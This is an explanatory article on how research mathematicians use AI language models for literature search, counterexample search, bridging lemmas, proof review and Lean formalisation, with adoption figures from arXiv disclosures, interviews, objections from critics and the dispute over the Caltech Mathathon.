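# How mathematicians use AI in research: literature search, counterexample search, bridging lemmas, proof review and Lean formalisation

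## The five tasks and what it costs to check each answer

Mathematicians use artificial intelligence (AI) at nearly every stage of research. Five uses are common: finding earlier work on a question, looking for examples that would refute a claim, proving small technical statements, reviewing a draft, and translating a finished proof into code that a computer can check. The AI is usually a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that answers in text or code, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The practice is spreading fast. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) found in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* that 3,575 of the 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between March and late August 2026 disclosed some use of AI.

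### Proofs, conjectures, lemmas and referees

Mathematicians accept a claim as established only when someone has proved it. A proof is a chain of deductions from definitions and earlier results that covers every case. For example, checking individual sums cannot prove that two odd numbers always add up to an even number, because there are infinitely many odd numbers. But any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers, so their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even. According to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement of professional values endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, proof provides the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why the conclusion is true.

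A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has yet proved. A single counterexample, an object for which the claim fails, disproves it. A lemma is a proved statement used as a step towards a larger theorem. Long proofs contain many lemmas, and some, called bridging lemmas, only connect two parts of the argument, for example by bounding an error term or showing that a formula still holds at the edge of its range. Bridging lemmas are not the purpose of a paper, but its proof fails if one is false.

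A journal editor sends a submitted paper to one or more referees, specialists who report on its correctness and interest. Refereeing is slow and misses errors. Shurui Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, points out in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that journal papers contain errors, and LLMs are trained partly on these papers.

### What an LLM does and what a proof assistant does

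An LLM breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Liu writes the model as a function p_θ from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary, where θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. The function does not test whether a sentence is true. Training has made correct mathematics a much more likely continuation, but a wrong proof still reads as fluently as a right one.

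Most current LLMs also run inside a harness, software that gives the model prompts, tools and earlier results. When the model's output contains a request to search the literature or run a program, the harness does so and adds the result to the text that the model continues. This lets the model use papers and computations rather than only what it learned in training.

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of proofs written in a formal language, along with the definitions and statements they use. Research mathematicians mostly use Lean and mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems. A small core of Lean, called the kernel, does the final checking, so trust in a Lean proof depends on the kernel and not on the proof's author. This makes Lean well suited to use with an LLM, because the kernel will reject the model's incorrect proofs, however many it produces.

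### The order in which a project meets the tasks

Literature search comes first because someone may have already answered the question, perhaps using another field's terms. In January 2026 an OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, produced proofs for several of the many questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Liu reports that one of these questions had appeared on the 2012 test used to select China's team for a school mathematics olympiad.

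If the question is open, it helps to look for counterexamples before trying to prove the claim. A mathematician can ask an LLM for likely counterexamples, or for a program that searches for them, and an afternoon of this may save months of work on a false statement. If none turns up, the mathematician plans the proof and gives the model the bridging lemmas one at a time, each with its exact statement. An LLM then reviews the finished draft before a referee sees it. Formalisation, the translation of the statement and its proof into a proof assistant's language, usually comes last.

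Real projects return to earlier tasks. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) used LLM agents (models that carry out many steps and use tools) with separate roles for exploring the literature, conjecturing, proving and verifying. When the proof search stalled, the authors sent the agents back to the literature. Numerical experiments tested conjectures and turned up counterexamples. The authors introduced Lean midway through the project because the agents hallucinated and the LLM verifiers missed errors. They then wrote up the proof ideas largely by hand.

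AI systems now also solve famous open problems outright, and credit for those results is far more disputed than credit for the help described here. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and released it as Lean code. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human being could reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof.

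### Finding an answer and checking it

An AI answer is useful when checking it takes much less work than finding it. This idea is older than LLMs, and a result from 1966 is a good example.

In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that, for n greater than 2, it takes at least n nth powers to add up to another nth power. Three cubes can do it, since 3³ + 4³ + 5³ = 6³, and by Euler's rule two cubes cannot. For fifth powers the rule demands at least five. The conjecture stood for nearly two centuries, until Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers*, reported four fifth powers that add up to a fifth:

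27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

They found the equation by direct search on a CDC 6600, the most powerful computer of its day. There are about 18 million ways to choose four whole numbers between 1 and 143, repeats allowed, and no obvious reason to look at this set before any other. Anyone can check the result with a calculator that shows enough digits:

| Number | Fifth power |
|---|---|
| 27 | 14,348,907 |
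| 84 | 4,182,119,424 |
| 110 | 16,105,100,000 |
| 133 | 41,615,795,893 |
| Sum | 61,917,364,224 |
| 144 | 61,917,364,224 |

Checking the equation takes about a minute and doesn't require knowing how Lander and Parkin searched or whether their program had bugs. The four numbers are a certificate, meaning data that anyone can use to confirm an answer by a short, mechanical check. A certificate supports only its own claim, however. Lander and Parkin also said that theirs was the smallest such example, but the equation is no evidence for that, and confirming it requires repeating the search.

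The check also has to be exact. In *Four Fifths = A Fifth*, Brian Hayes (2014) describes finding the equation in a 1970 paper with 84 misprinted as 85. When he computed the two sides, they differed by 254,933,701. He later noticed that he could have caught the misprint without computing anything, because three of the four numbers on one side were now odd, so their fifth powers had to add up to an odd number, while 144⁵ is even. Hayes also gives a near miss that is much harder to catch. The fifth powers of 30, 69, 82 and 86 add up to 9,999,999,957, which is 43 less than 100⁵. A calculator that rounds to eight digits would show the two sides as equal.

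How reliable an AI must be to save time depends on how long its answers take to check. Suppose that finding an answer by hand takes F hours, checking one AI answer takes C hours, and each AI answer is right with probability p. If the attempts are independent, it takes 1/p of them on average to get a right answer, so checking takes C/p hours. The AI therefore saves time when p is greater than C/F. On a ten-hour problem with a one-minute check, a model that is right once in a hundred tries requires 100 minutes of checking on average and saves more than eight hours. If the check takes five hours, the model has to be right more than half the time to be worth using. Some problems are beyond a given model, and then all the checking is wasted. The calculation also assumes that the check catches every wrong answer, which is true of checking arithmetic but much less true of checking an argument by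 reading it.

Counterexamples also keep getting easier to find. Hayes's short program found Lander and Parkin's equation in about 30 seconds on a 2014 laptop. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks that AI is making mathematical ideas in general easier to generate and that verifying them is the new bottleneck.

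A recent case resembles Euler's. The Jacobian conjecture was that if a map from space to itself has polynomial coordinates, and its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number at every point, then another polynomial map undoes it. In July 2026 Alpöge, working with Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample in three dimensions. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) explains that his map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can undo it. Substituting the two points takes a few minutes by hand, and confirming that the determinant equals −2 everywhere takes longer but is routine calculus.

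### What the check consists of, task by task

To check a literature search, a mathematician opens the cited paper, finds the theorem and compares its hypotheses with the ones at hand. This exposes a hallucinated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist, almost at once. It takes a little longer to catch a citation to a real paper that doesn't contain the result. People made this mistake long before LLMs. When Hayes followed up the reference in the 1970 paper, it led to another 1966 paper by Lander and Parkin that didn't mention fifth powers. If the model reports that nobody has proved the result, there is no paper to open, and the answer is only as reliable as the search.

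A mathematician checks a proposed counterexample by computing whether the object satisfies the hypotheses and violates the conclusion. Because the answer is a definite yes or no, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, treats counterexample search as the clearest case of easy verification. The most common mistake is to test the conclusion but forget one of the hypotheses.

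To check a bridging lemma, somebody has to read the argument line by line, and the time this takes depends on its length and on how well the reader knows the area. Tao warns in OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026) that AI can produce arguments that look polished and hide the weak step. This checking can still be worthwhile. Ernest Ryu, a specialist in optimisation, used ChatGPT in 2025 on a question that had been open since 1983. He told Quanta Magazine for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that it kept giving him incorrect proofs with useful correct steps in them. He checked each attempt, kept the sound parts and fed them back. After about twelve hours he had a proof of a simplified version, and the full result followed some days later. Ryu had tried the problem before and could spot a bad step quickly; a newcomer might have spent longer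 on checking alone than he spent on the whole project.

AI saves mathematicians less work as the text they have to check gets longer. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes 100 papers a day, one of them wrong. A mathematician would have to spend every day checking them all, mostly confirming correct work, and might still miss the bad one. This thought experiment explains why mathematicians do better to give AI a precisely stated lemma with a one-page proof than a whole theorem.

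In proof review, the mathematician supplies the argument, the LLM lists suspected errors, and the mathematician checks each flagged line. A false alarm takes a few minutes to dismiss, so an LLM that is often wrong can still be worth using. An empty list is harder to use because the LLM may have missed an error. Liu reports that twelve rounds of review with leading models found no error in a proof about the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, while OSVerify, a checking program that Liu helped to build, found one.

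In formalisation, the kernel checks the proof, and a person checks that the formal statement matches the intended claim, a property called statement fidelity. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of LLMs in formal mathematics, points out that a checked proof establishes only the formal statement, under its stated assumptions. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so if someone formalises Euler's conjecture and forgets to require positive numbers, 0⁵ + 0⁵ + 0⁵ + 1⁵ = 1⁵ refutes the resulting statement. The kernel will accept that refutation because the equation is true.

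## Which uses mathematicians accept, and how we know

There appears to be no representative survey of which of these five uses mathematicians accept. It is reasonable to expect most to accept all five, since a mathematician can check what the AI produces in each. The available evidence is indirect and comes from disclosures in papers, interviews with a few dozen mathematicians, and the published arguments of supporters and critics. It is good evidence that use is growing very fast, but much weaker evidence that mathematicians approve.

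### What authors disclose in their papers

In the largest study, Jin and colleagues downloaded all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026 and had an LLM, GPT-5.6 Terra, fill in a questionnaire about each one. The LLM had to mark which of eight kinds of AI use the authors disclosed, rate its confidence from 1 to 3, and support every answer with a word-for-word quotation. It only had to find and classify what the authors wrote about their tools, not judge any mathematics.

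Proof construction, problem formulation, formalisation and verification, and other research assistance count as substantive uses, meaning that the AI contributed to the research itself. The other four kinds are language and formatting, code and computation, literature and references, and other minor help. Of the 3,575 papers that disclosed any AI use, 1,712 disclosed substantive use. A paper can fall under several kinds, so the rows below overlap. The August column covers only the first 20 days.

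| Disclosed use | Papers, March to August | Share of March papers | Share of August papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI | 3,575 | 4.75% | 24.14% |
| Any substantive use | 1,712 | 1.39% | 14.09% |
| Proof construction | 1,225 | 0.95% | 9.92% |
| Formalisation and verification | 427 | 0.44% | 3.66% |
| Language and formatting | 2,108 | 3.13% | 14.29% |
| Code and computation | 1,229 | 1.84% | 7.49% |
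| Literature and references | 524 | 0.63% | 4.35% |

In March, one paper in 21 disclosed some use of AI. By August, almost one in four did, and one in seven disclosed substantive use.

These categories match the five tasks only roughly. Proof construction covers whole theorems as well as bridging lemmas, so the 1,225 papers are not a count of bridging lemmas alone. Counterexample search has no category of its own, and the nearest figure comes from the 717 named open problems in the papers with substantive use. The LLM classed 510 of these as fully resolved, 329 as true and 181 as false. Refutations are therefore common, but the figure doesn't count the counterexample searches that found nothing. The LLM also took these labels from the papers' own descriptions, and a paper that claims to refute a conjecture may contain an error.

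The figure for literature search is almost certainly too low. Mathematicians don't usually declare that they used Google to find a paper, and many probably see no more reason to declare that they used ChatGPT. The table therefore partly reflects which uses authors think they have to mention.

Adoption also varies widely by field. Substantive use appears in 13.11% of papers in metric geometry and 11.74% in combinatorics, but in only 2.21% of papers on partial differential equations and 1.91% in numerical analysis. The use is spread across many mathematicians. The 1,712 papers have 2,764 distinct authors, and 83.6% of them appear on just one paper.

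Jin and colleagues could see only disclosed use, so the true figures are higher, though it is hard to say by how much. Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026) report a survey of over 1,000 researchers in which 69% used AI tools frequently or occasionally for research or publishing, but it was not specific to mathematicians. Some of the rise between March and August may also come from authors becoming more willing to disclose, since the Leiden Declaration of June 2026 asked them to. The LLM's error rate is unknown. Jin and colleagues narrowed the papers to about 5,000 candidates with a keyword search and began checking a sample by hand, but more than ten volunteers were still checking when the study appeared.

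Even a perfect count would not measure approval, because people use tools they have misgivings about. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, twice gave GPT-5.6 Pro a problem he had spent considerable time on, and both times it solved it on the first attempt. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Gowers was glad to have the answers but found the experience unpleasant, and he worries that AI may destroy mathematical culture.

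### What mathematicians tell interviewers

Interviews give more direct evidence of opinion, though the samples are small. *The Social Proof*, published in December 2025, draws on a year of conversations with thirty mathematicians, from doctoral students to emeritus professors. The interviewer mostly asked them to describe the last time they started a new problem, looked for a lemma, or thought a machine should be doing the work, rather than asking for their views about AI.

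The interviewer concluded that mathematicians now routinely use AI to prove small technical lemmas, typeset handwritten notes, draw diagrams and write simulation scripts, and that many also use it to navigate the literature. During 2025, attitudes had shifted from irritation to a practical acceptance that AI helps with some tasks. The main complaints were about made-up citations and the chat format. Thomas Leblé, a researcher at the French national research centre CNRS, objected that each small correction produces a whole new text to check. *The Social Proof* gives no counts, so we can't tell how many of the thirty interviewees delegate lemmas. Most of the interviewees it names work in France.

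A reporter did a second set of interviews at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026. He spoke to more than twenty people, from Fields Medallists to incoming graduate students, for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. They most often mentioned using AI to learn techniques from unfamiliar parts of the literature. Jeremy Avigad, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said that many of his colleagues use AI this way, and that people feel less threatened by a powerful search engine than by a system that proves results.

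Avigad's remark suggests why some of the five tasks meet less resistance than others. Mathematicians earn credit for proofs, and hardly anyone has built a career on finding references. Even the heaviest user the reporter met, Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, decides on the project and its methods before he asks AI for anything. He pays $200 a month for an agent that searches the literature, fills gaps in proofs and reviews his drafts, but he wants it to process his own ideas faster, not replace them.

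The closest thing to a survey on acceptable uses covers only formalisation. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) reports usable answers collected in late 2025 from 31 people, recruited mainly through mailing lists and X. Of the 27 who gave a meaningful answer about the role they wanted for AI, 19 wanted it to automate core parts of formalisation and 11 mentioned using it to discover proofs. Eighteen wanted to keep high-level control of the work, and four would never want to use AI. The researchers derived these categories from free-text answers, so a respondent who did not mention proof discovery may not have thought of it. People who answer a call on a Lean mailing list are also likely to be keener on automation than their colleagues. Collins and colleagues call for a more systematic survey.

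Users also disagree about how much AI helps. Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, often uses LLMs, mostly to write code and search the literature. In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2026) estimates that they speed up his research by no more than about 15%, because he spends little time on those tasks and is limited mainly by his own understanding. If coding and searching took 13 of every 100 hours, a tool that did both instantly would make research about 15% faster. Abhishek Saha, a number theorist at Queen Mary University of London, spent a day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would previously have taken him weeks, according to The Decoder. Each man is estimating his own speed. Pixton warns that his estimate may not apply to others, since LLMs seem to do worse on open-ended problems, such as finding a good formula for some quantity, than on statements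 to prove or refute, and many of his problems are open-ended.

Published opinion on the profession's mood is just as divided. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, describes departments in turmoil and calls this perhaps the deepest crisis in the history of the subject. In the same month, Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, found the responses on mathematical blogs generally positive and encouraging. Neither surveyed mathematicians. The broadest claim of agreement comes from an article by Johan Commelin, Akshay Venkatesh and others, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). They report broad agreement that mathematicians should adopt new technology only in ways rooted in their own values, but a mathematician could hold that view and still reject all five uses.

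### Objections to using AI, and the replies

Critics differ over which uses they would refuse. Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, argues for total opposition. He rejects even the now common practice of using an LLM to check a manuscript for mistakes, because he thinks it could easily lead to machines doing the refereeing. Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, has called for a moratorium on asking LLMs to prove new theorems, according to Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip*. Taken literally, that would rule out AI proofs of bridging lemmas but not literature search. Chu also wants mathematicians to stop collaborating with AI companies.

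Other protests target the companies rather than the tools. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medallists signed a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). Weinreich says that 8,000 people have since endorsed it. One of the 25 is Terence Tao, who uses ChatGPT in his own research, so signing the declaration doesn't show that someone objects to any of the five tasks.

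#### Loss of understanding

Many critics fear that mathematics will end up with more theorems and fewer people who understand them. Gowers imagines a vastly larger literature with no community of experts who share an understanding of it. Weinreich asks whether mathematicians best understand papers they have refereed, rough sketches, or results they have written up themselves. If they best understand what they have written up, an AI that writes the proof removes the step that produces the understanding.

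A machine proof can be correct and still teach people very little. Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, gives an example that is much older than LLMs. A group is a set with an associative multiplication, an identity element and an inverse for every element; the non-zero fractions are one. Textbooks define groups with several axioms, but the program OTTER proved that a single equation is enough:

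x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

Every group satisfies this equation, because the left side simplifies to u. The hard part is to show that anything satisfying it must be a group. OTTER's proof takes about thirty lines. Venkatesh prints the first three and invites the reader to work out how each follows from the one before. Splitting the steps into smaller ones that a person can follow makes the proof unmanageably long. He says he could never use this definition in a course.

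One reply is that mathematicians would keep seeking understanding however many proofs they had. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, imagines a library with a proof of every theorem and expert guides to explain them. He thinks mathematicians would be delighted and start at once on understanding what they found. Kirwin Hampshire, another mathematician, also imagines an infinite library but finds it a nightmare, because for him the point is to create mathematics and not only to absorb it. The two agree about what AI may do but disagree about what mathematicians want from their work, and better models will not settle that disagreement.

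Another reply is to give explanations the kind of academic credit that has gone to new proofs. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes this in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He observes that proofs have served as a stand-in for understanding, and that this fails once a machine can produce a proof without understanding. The problem can also arise without machines. Early in his career the geometer William Thurston proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, but he explained his methods poorly, and other mathematicians left the field.

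This objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. After a literature search, somebody still has to read the paper it finds, and Neckrasov says he reads with more motivation when he knows that he needs exactly that result. An experienced researcher loses little by handing over bridging lemmas, but a student may lose a lot, because supervisors have traditionally taught research through problems of about this difficulty.

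#### Unequal access and training data

The best tools cost money, and companies do not release all of them. The $200 a month Neckrasov pays is more than many students can afford, and the OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture of Erdős in May 2026 was not available to the public at the time. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that companies often keep key details of their methods private, which conflicts with the principle that anyone may build on new research. Price matters most for hard lemmas, where the stronger and more expensive models do better. Ordinary subscriptions are enough for much literature search, and several systems that write Lean proofs are free.

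Objections about training data are harder to answer. According to The Next Web (2026), the Leiden Declaration's drafters do not want companies to use mathematicians' work without consent to train systems for warfare or mass surveillance. A user can make sure that the people whose ideas an LLM draws on are cited, but only the companies can address consent, because they train the model before anyone uses it. In September 2026, nine leading mathematicians set up a group to advise companies on how they deal with mathematics. The early signs are poor. According to *Statements* (2026) from the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), the group began by advising companies not to try their internal models on advanced problems, but in October OpenAI released over 700 files of purported results. The AHM responded by urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

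#### Choosing not to use AI

Some mathematicians avoid AI, and Weinreich's essay suggests that they adopt labels such as "AI vegetarian" or "AI vegan" so that collaborators know their position. He wants departments to reserve some posts for them and to give AI-free papers more weight in promotion. About 150 mathematicians wrote to him after he circulated the essay, and their response led to the founding of the AHM, which had about 700 members by late September.

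Weinreich rejects the belief that mathematicians must use AI to stay current. The evidence is mixed. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes two recent collaborations that made important advances, one of which excluded generative AI on ethical grounds while the other relied on it. Pixton's 15% also suggests that abstainers give up little in some areas. Saha's weeks of work in a day suggest that they already give up a lot in others, and they will give up more if models keep improving.

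### The Caltech Mathathon

In autumn 2026 a dispute over a student competition tested these objections in practice. In August a few Caltech students had asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits for an event where teams would use AI to work on open problems. Anthropic agreed, and OpenAI matched the sum. On the original website, Caltech Mathathon (2026), the organisers promised a hundred teams 40 hours with leading models. The teams would then defend their results before mathematicians, who would assess how well each team understood its own work.

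Chu drafted the *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which asked the organisers to suspend the event. Its signatories objected that forty hours was too short to understand, solve and communicate a problem. They said undergraduates might not be able to verify what the models produced, leaving other mathematicians to check it unpaid. People already working on the same problems might have to abandon their projects, and the companies would take the credit. The signatories also saw no realistic future in which every researcher would have $20,000 in AI credits, the amount each team would get if $2 million were split among a hundred teams. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist and a director of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn, was among the early signatories.

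According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, about 2,000 mathematicians signed the letter, and about 2,000 people applied to take part or judge. Tao and Sergei Gukov, a professor at Caltech, brought organisers and signatories together. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested that the teams look for new proofs of old results instead of working on open problems. In late September the two sides announced a format based on her idea. The organisers would publish a list of problems, teams would work on them for 40 hours, and some teams would then spend two months revising and writing up their results with mentors. OpenAI dropped its sponsorship during the talks, and Anthropic and the organisers agreed to part ways. A nonprofit led by Tao and the trading firm XTX Markets took over the funding and logistics, and the organisers rescheduled the event for mid-November.

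The new format answers several of the complaints. The theorems are already in the literature, so nobody loses a race to prove them. A wrong proof of a known theorem does less harm than a wrong proof of an open conjecture, because the statement is true either way. During the two months with mentors, the people who produced the proofs check and explain them. Brian Zhao, one of the organisers, has been collecting existing proofs that are long and hard to understand, including a 1963 proof of more than 250 pages. A shorter proof of such a result would add to understanding, which critics say AI does not do.

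The compromise is weak evidence of general acceptance, because only some of the signatories and organisers negotiated it and the other signatories did not vote on it. But it suggests that many critics objected less to students using AI than to the speed, the sponsors and the unpaid checking.

### The conditions on which acceptance rests

Pavel Etingof, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026), a guide for students that recommends AI for all five tasks. His main rule is that students should keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI. In practice, this means he accepts AI use on three conditions: a person checks the output, a person takes responsibility for the result, and the paper declares the use of AI.

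Etingof says that checking an AI proof means understanding every line, rewriting it, and being able to explain it on the spot. To save time, he suggests first giving the proof to a second model with a note that the user is sceptical, and reading it only once the models agree. He adds that their agreement is weak evidence, since they may share training data and make similar errors. He also tells students to try a problem themselves before asking for a solution. They may ask AI for hints or extra exercises, but he advises against having it solve exercises set by a mentor or advisor. He compares that to training for a marathon on a motorcycle.

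Human authors are fully responsible for a paper's content, including any mistakes the model made. They are also responsible for plagiarism, which can occur when an LLM reproduces someone's argument without naming the source. Etingof therefore advises students to ask the model which sources it used, look them up independently and cite the originals. An author who does all this keeps full credit for the paper.

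For any creative contribution, he advises authors to say which models they used and what each one did. His guide ends with a test of all three conditions. If the chat history disappeared, would the author still understand everything in the paper, be able to reproduce it, and be willing to take responsibility for it?

Support for the first two conditions extends well beyond people who like AI. The Mathathon's organisers had planned from the start to make teams defend their results, and the signatories of the letter complained that the teams would not have time to understand those results. Jennifer Chu (2026) reports in *Following the "mathocalypse," mathematicians consider the future* that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, told an MIT panel in November that mathematics needs human understanding to be important. Declaration is harder to judge, because a study of disclosures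 cannot count authors who did not disclose their AI use. Meeting all three conditions would not satisfy Weinreich, who thinks that mathematicians gain their understanding by writing a proof, not by checking one.

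## Searching the literature

Finding an earlier answer to a problem, or a theorem that would help solve it, is hard because the mathematical literature is so large. Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, count more than 690,000 mathematics papers on arXiv alone. They also cite a study of over 14,000 withdrawn arXiv preprints, which found that 2.5% were withdrawn because their results were already in the literature.

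The main obstacle to finding papers is vocabulary. The Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem gives conditions under which a differential equation has exactly one solution. A control theorist who wanted versions of it without continuity in time told the interviewer for *The Social Proof* that the relevant papers might use another name or phrase the idea differently. Olivier Dudas, a representation theorist in Marseille, searched for "theta correspondence" and found nothing. Papers in that area use π for objects he was used to calling ρ, so he couldn't skim them either. He says he would never have found one of the papers he eventually relied on without already knowing what to look for.

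### How semantic search works

Keyword search returns documents that contain the words in the query. Semantic search returns texts whose meaning is close to the query, even if they share no words with it. It relies on an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training arranges the vectors so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

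cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Suppose each vector had only two numbers and the query became (3, 4). A theorem at (4, 3) would score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and a theorem at (4, −3) would score (12 − 12)/25 = 0. The program would return the first theorem and leave out the second.

Alexander and colleagues at the University of Washington built TheoremSearch, a search engine for 9.2 million theorems, lemmas, propositions and corollaries, 99.5% of them from arXiv. An LLM wrote a short plain-English description of each statement, and an embedding model turned each description into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The program turns a user's query into a vector in the same way. It picks a few hundred candidates using a compressed copy of the vectors that keeps one bit per number, then ranks them by cosine similarity to the query. The search takes about three seconds.

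Descriptions of theorems help with search because embedding models handle symbols badly. In a test with a small embedding model, the right theorem was among the first 20 results for 25.2% of queries when the model used descriptions, and 9.0% when it used the original LaTeX.

An LLM with web access reads the pages that its searches return and composes an answer from them. This takes a minute or more, but the model can notice that a paper implies a claim it doesn't state. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Problem 750 in the Erdős problems database, Thomas Bloom's public list of Erdős's questions, asks for a certain kind of graph in which every subgraph on m vertices contains an independent set (a set of vertices with no edges between them) of nearly m/2 vertices. GPT-5 found a 1982 paper that gives a partial answer but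 concerns bipartite subgraphs, whose vertices split into two independent sets. The paper shows that nearly all of the m vertices lie in such a subgraph. GPT-5 pointed out that the larger of the two sets must then contain nearly half of them.

The two kinds of search also work together. Alexander and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 a research question in algebraic geometry, and it gave a confident wrong answer. When they let it query TheoremSearch, it answered correctly and cited the theorems it had used. This one example shows that the combination can help, but not how often.

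### A search step by step

Pixton gives an example of a question that is hard to put into keywords. A spanning tree of a graph is a set of edges that connects all the vertices without forming a loop. In August 2025 his work in algebraic geometry suggested that every finite connected graph should have a natural vector space of polynomials, with one variable per vertex, whose dimension is the number of spanning trees. A triangle has three spanning trees, each made by removing one edge. The polynomials a + bx + cy form a space of dimension three, so the pattern is possible there. Pixton wanted to know whether anyone had described such a space for all graphs.

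The first step is to state the claim exactly and then restate it in the terms that other fields would use. For example, the number of spanning trees of a graph is also the determinant of a matrix built from the graph, the number of "parking functions" and the number of recurrent states of a "sandpile". Each of these terms has its own literature, and an LLM can suggest more terms. *Re²Math* (2026), a benchmark for finding the theorem that a proof step needs, has instructions for writing queries that also suit people. Under these instructions, a query names the mathematical objects, the standard terms and the strength of the result required, and leaves out generic words about the application. Very short queries do badly in the search engine TheoremSearch because its descriptions are several sentences long. Typing "Landau equation" twice gives better results than typing it once, and the engine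 now repeats short queries automatically.

The second step is to search by meaning, with both a theorem search engine and an LLM. If the question is on a list of open problems, the LLM should also be told explicitly to look for a solution despite the label. Pixton's search immediately got him very close to what he wanted. He doesn't name the papers, but one that fits is *Trees, parking functions, syzygies, and deformations of monomial ideals*, by Alexander Postnikov and Boris Shapiro. For any graph, it constructs two algebras from polynomials, each with dimension equal to the graph's number of spanning trees. Someone who searched for "vector space" and "rank" could easily have overlooked that title.

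Next, the mathematician opens each paper and reads the theorem. Pixton thinks reading LLM summaries of papers is one of the most dangerous things a mathematician can do with these tools, because the summaries leave out critical hypotheses. He would rather skim the introduction. The mathematician should then compare each of the theorem's hypotheses with those in their own problem, and check that the definitions match.

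Whether a paper solves a problem can depend on its definitions, as with Erdős problem 515. The problem is to find, for any function f that is differentiable everywhere in the complex plane and is not a polynomial, a path to infinity along which the integral of |f| to any negative power is finite. GPT-5 found a 1984 paper that proves a more general result about subharmonic functions, whose value at the centre of a circle is never more than their average around it. The logarithm of |f| is subharmonic, but it drops to minus infinity wherever f is zero, so the theorem settles problem 515 only if the paper's definition of subharmonic allows that value. The mathematicians running the search, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University and Mark Sellke of OpenAI, had to read the paper closely to confirm that it does.

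The search then continues through the references of the papers found and through later papers that cite them. This can confirm a match or find new ones. For problem 515, GPT-5 later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27. Pixton starts from the LLM's results and follows the citations himself.

Finally, the mathematician should record the date, the tools, the wording of each query, and which papers were rejected and why. Without this record, a co-author or referee can't tell whether "we found no earlier proof" is based on an afternoon of searching with five different sets of terminology or on one question to a chatbot.

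### How often the tools find the right theorem

To measure accuracy, Alexander and colleagues asked three research mathematicians to write 111 queries describing theorems they knew, from memory and without seeing the database. Alexander's team then checked whether each tool returned the exact theorem, or at least the paper containing it. The LLMs sometimes returned the correct theorem with the wrong number, which the team counted as a miss in the theorem columns.

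| Tool | Right theorem listed first | Right theorem in first 20 | Right paper in first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv's own search | cannot return theorems | cannot return theorems | 2.7% |
| Google, limited to arXiv | cannot return theorems | cannot return theorems | 37.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with search | 11.7% | 19.8% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.1% | 27.0% | not reported |
| TheoremSearch | 17.1% | 45.0% | 56.8% |
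| TheoremSearch with a second ranking model | 18.9% | 45.0% | 63.1% |

Gemini listed the right theorem first as often as the basic version of TheoremSearch did. TheoremSearch did better further down the list, partly because the LLMs tended to give several theorems from one paper before moving to the next. Gemini returned about 11 different papers per query and TheoremSearch about 17. TheoremSearch users should therefore read all 20 results.

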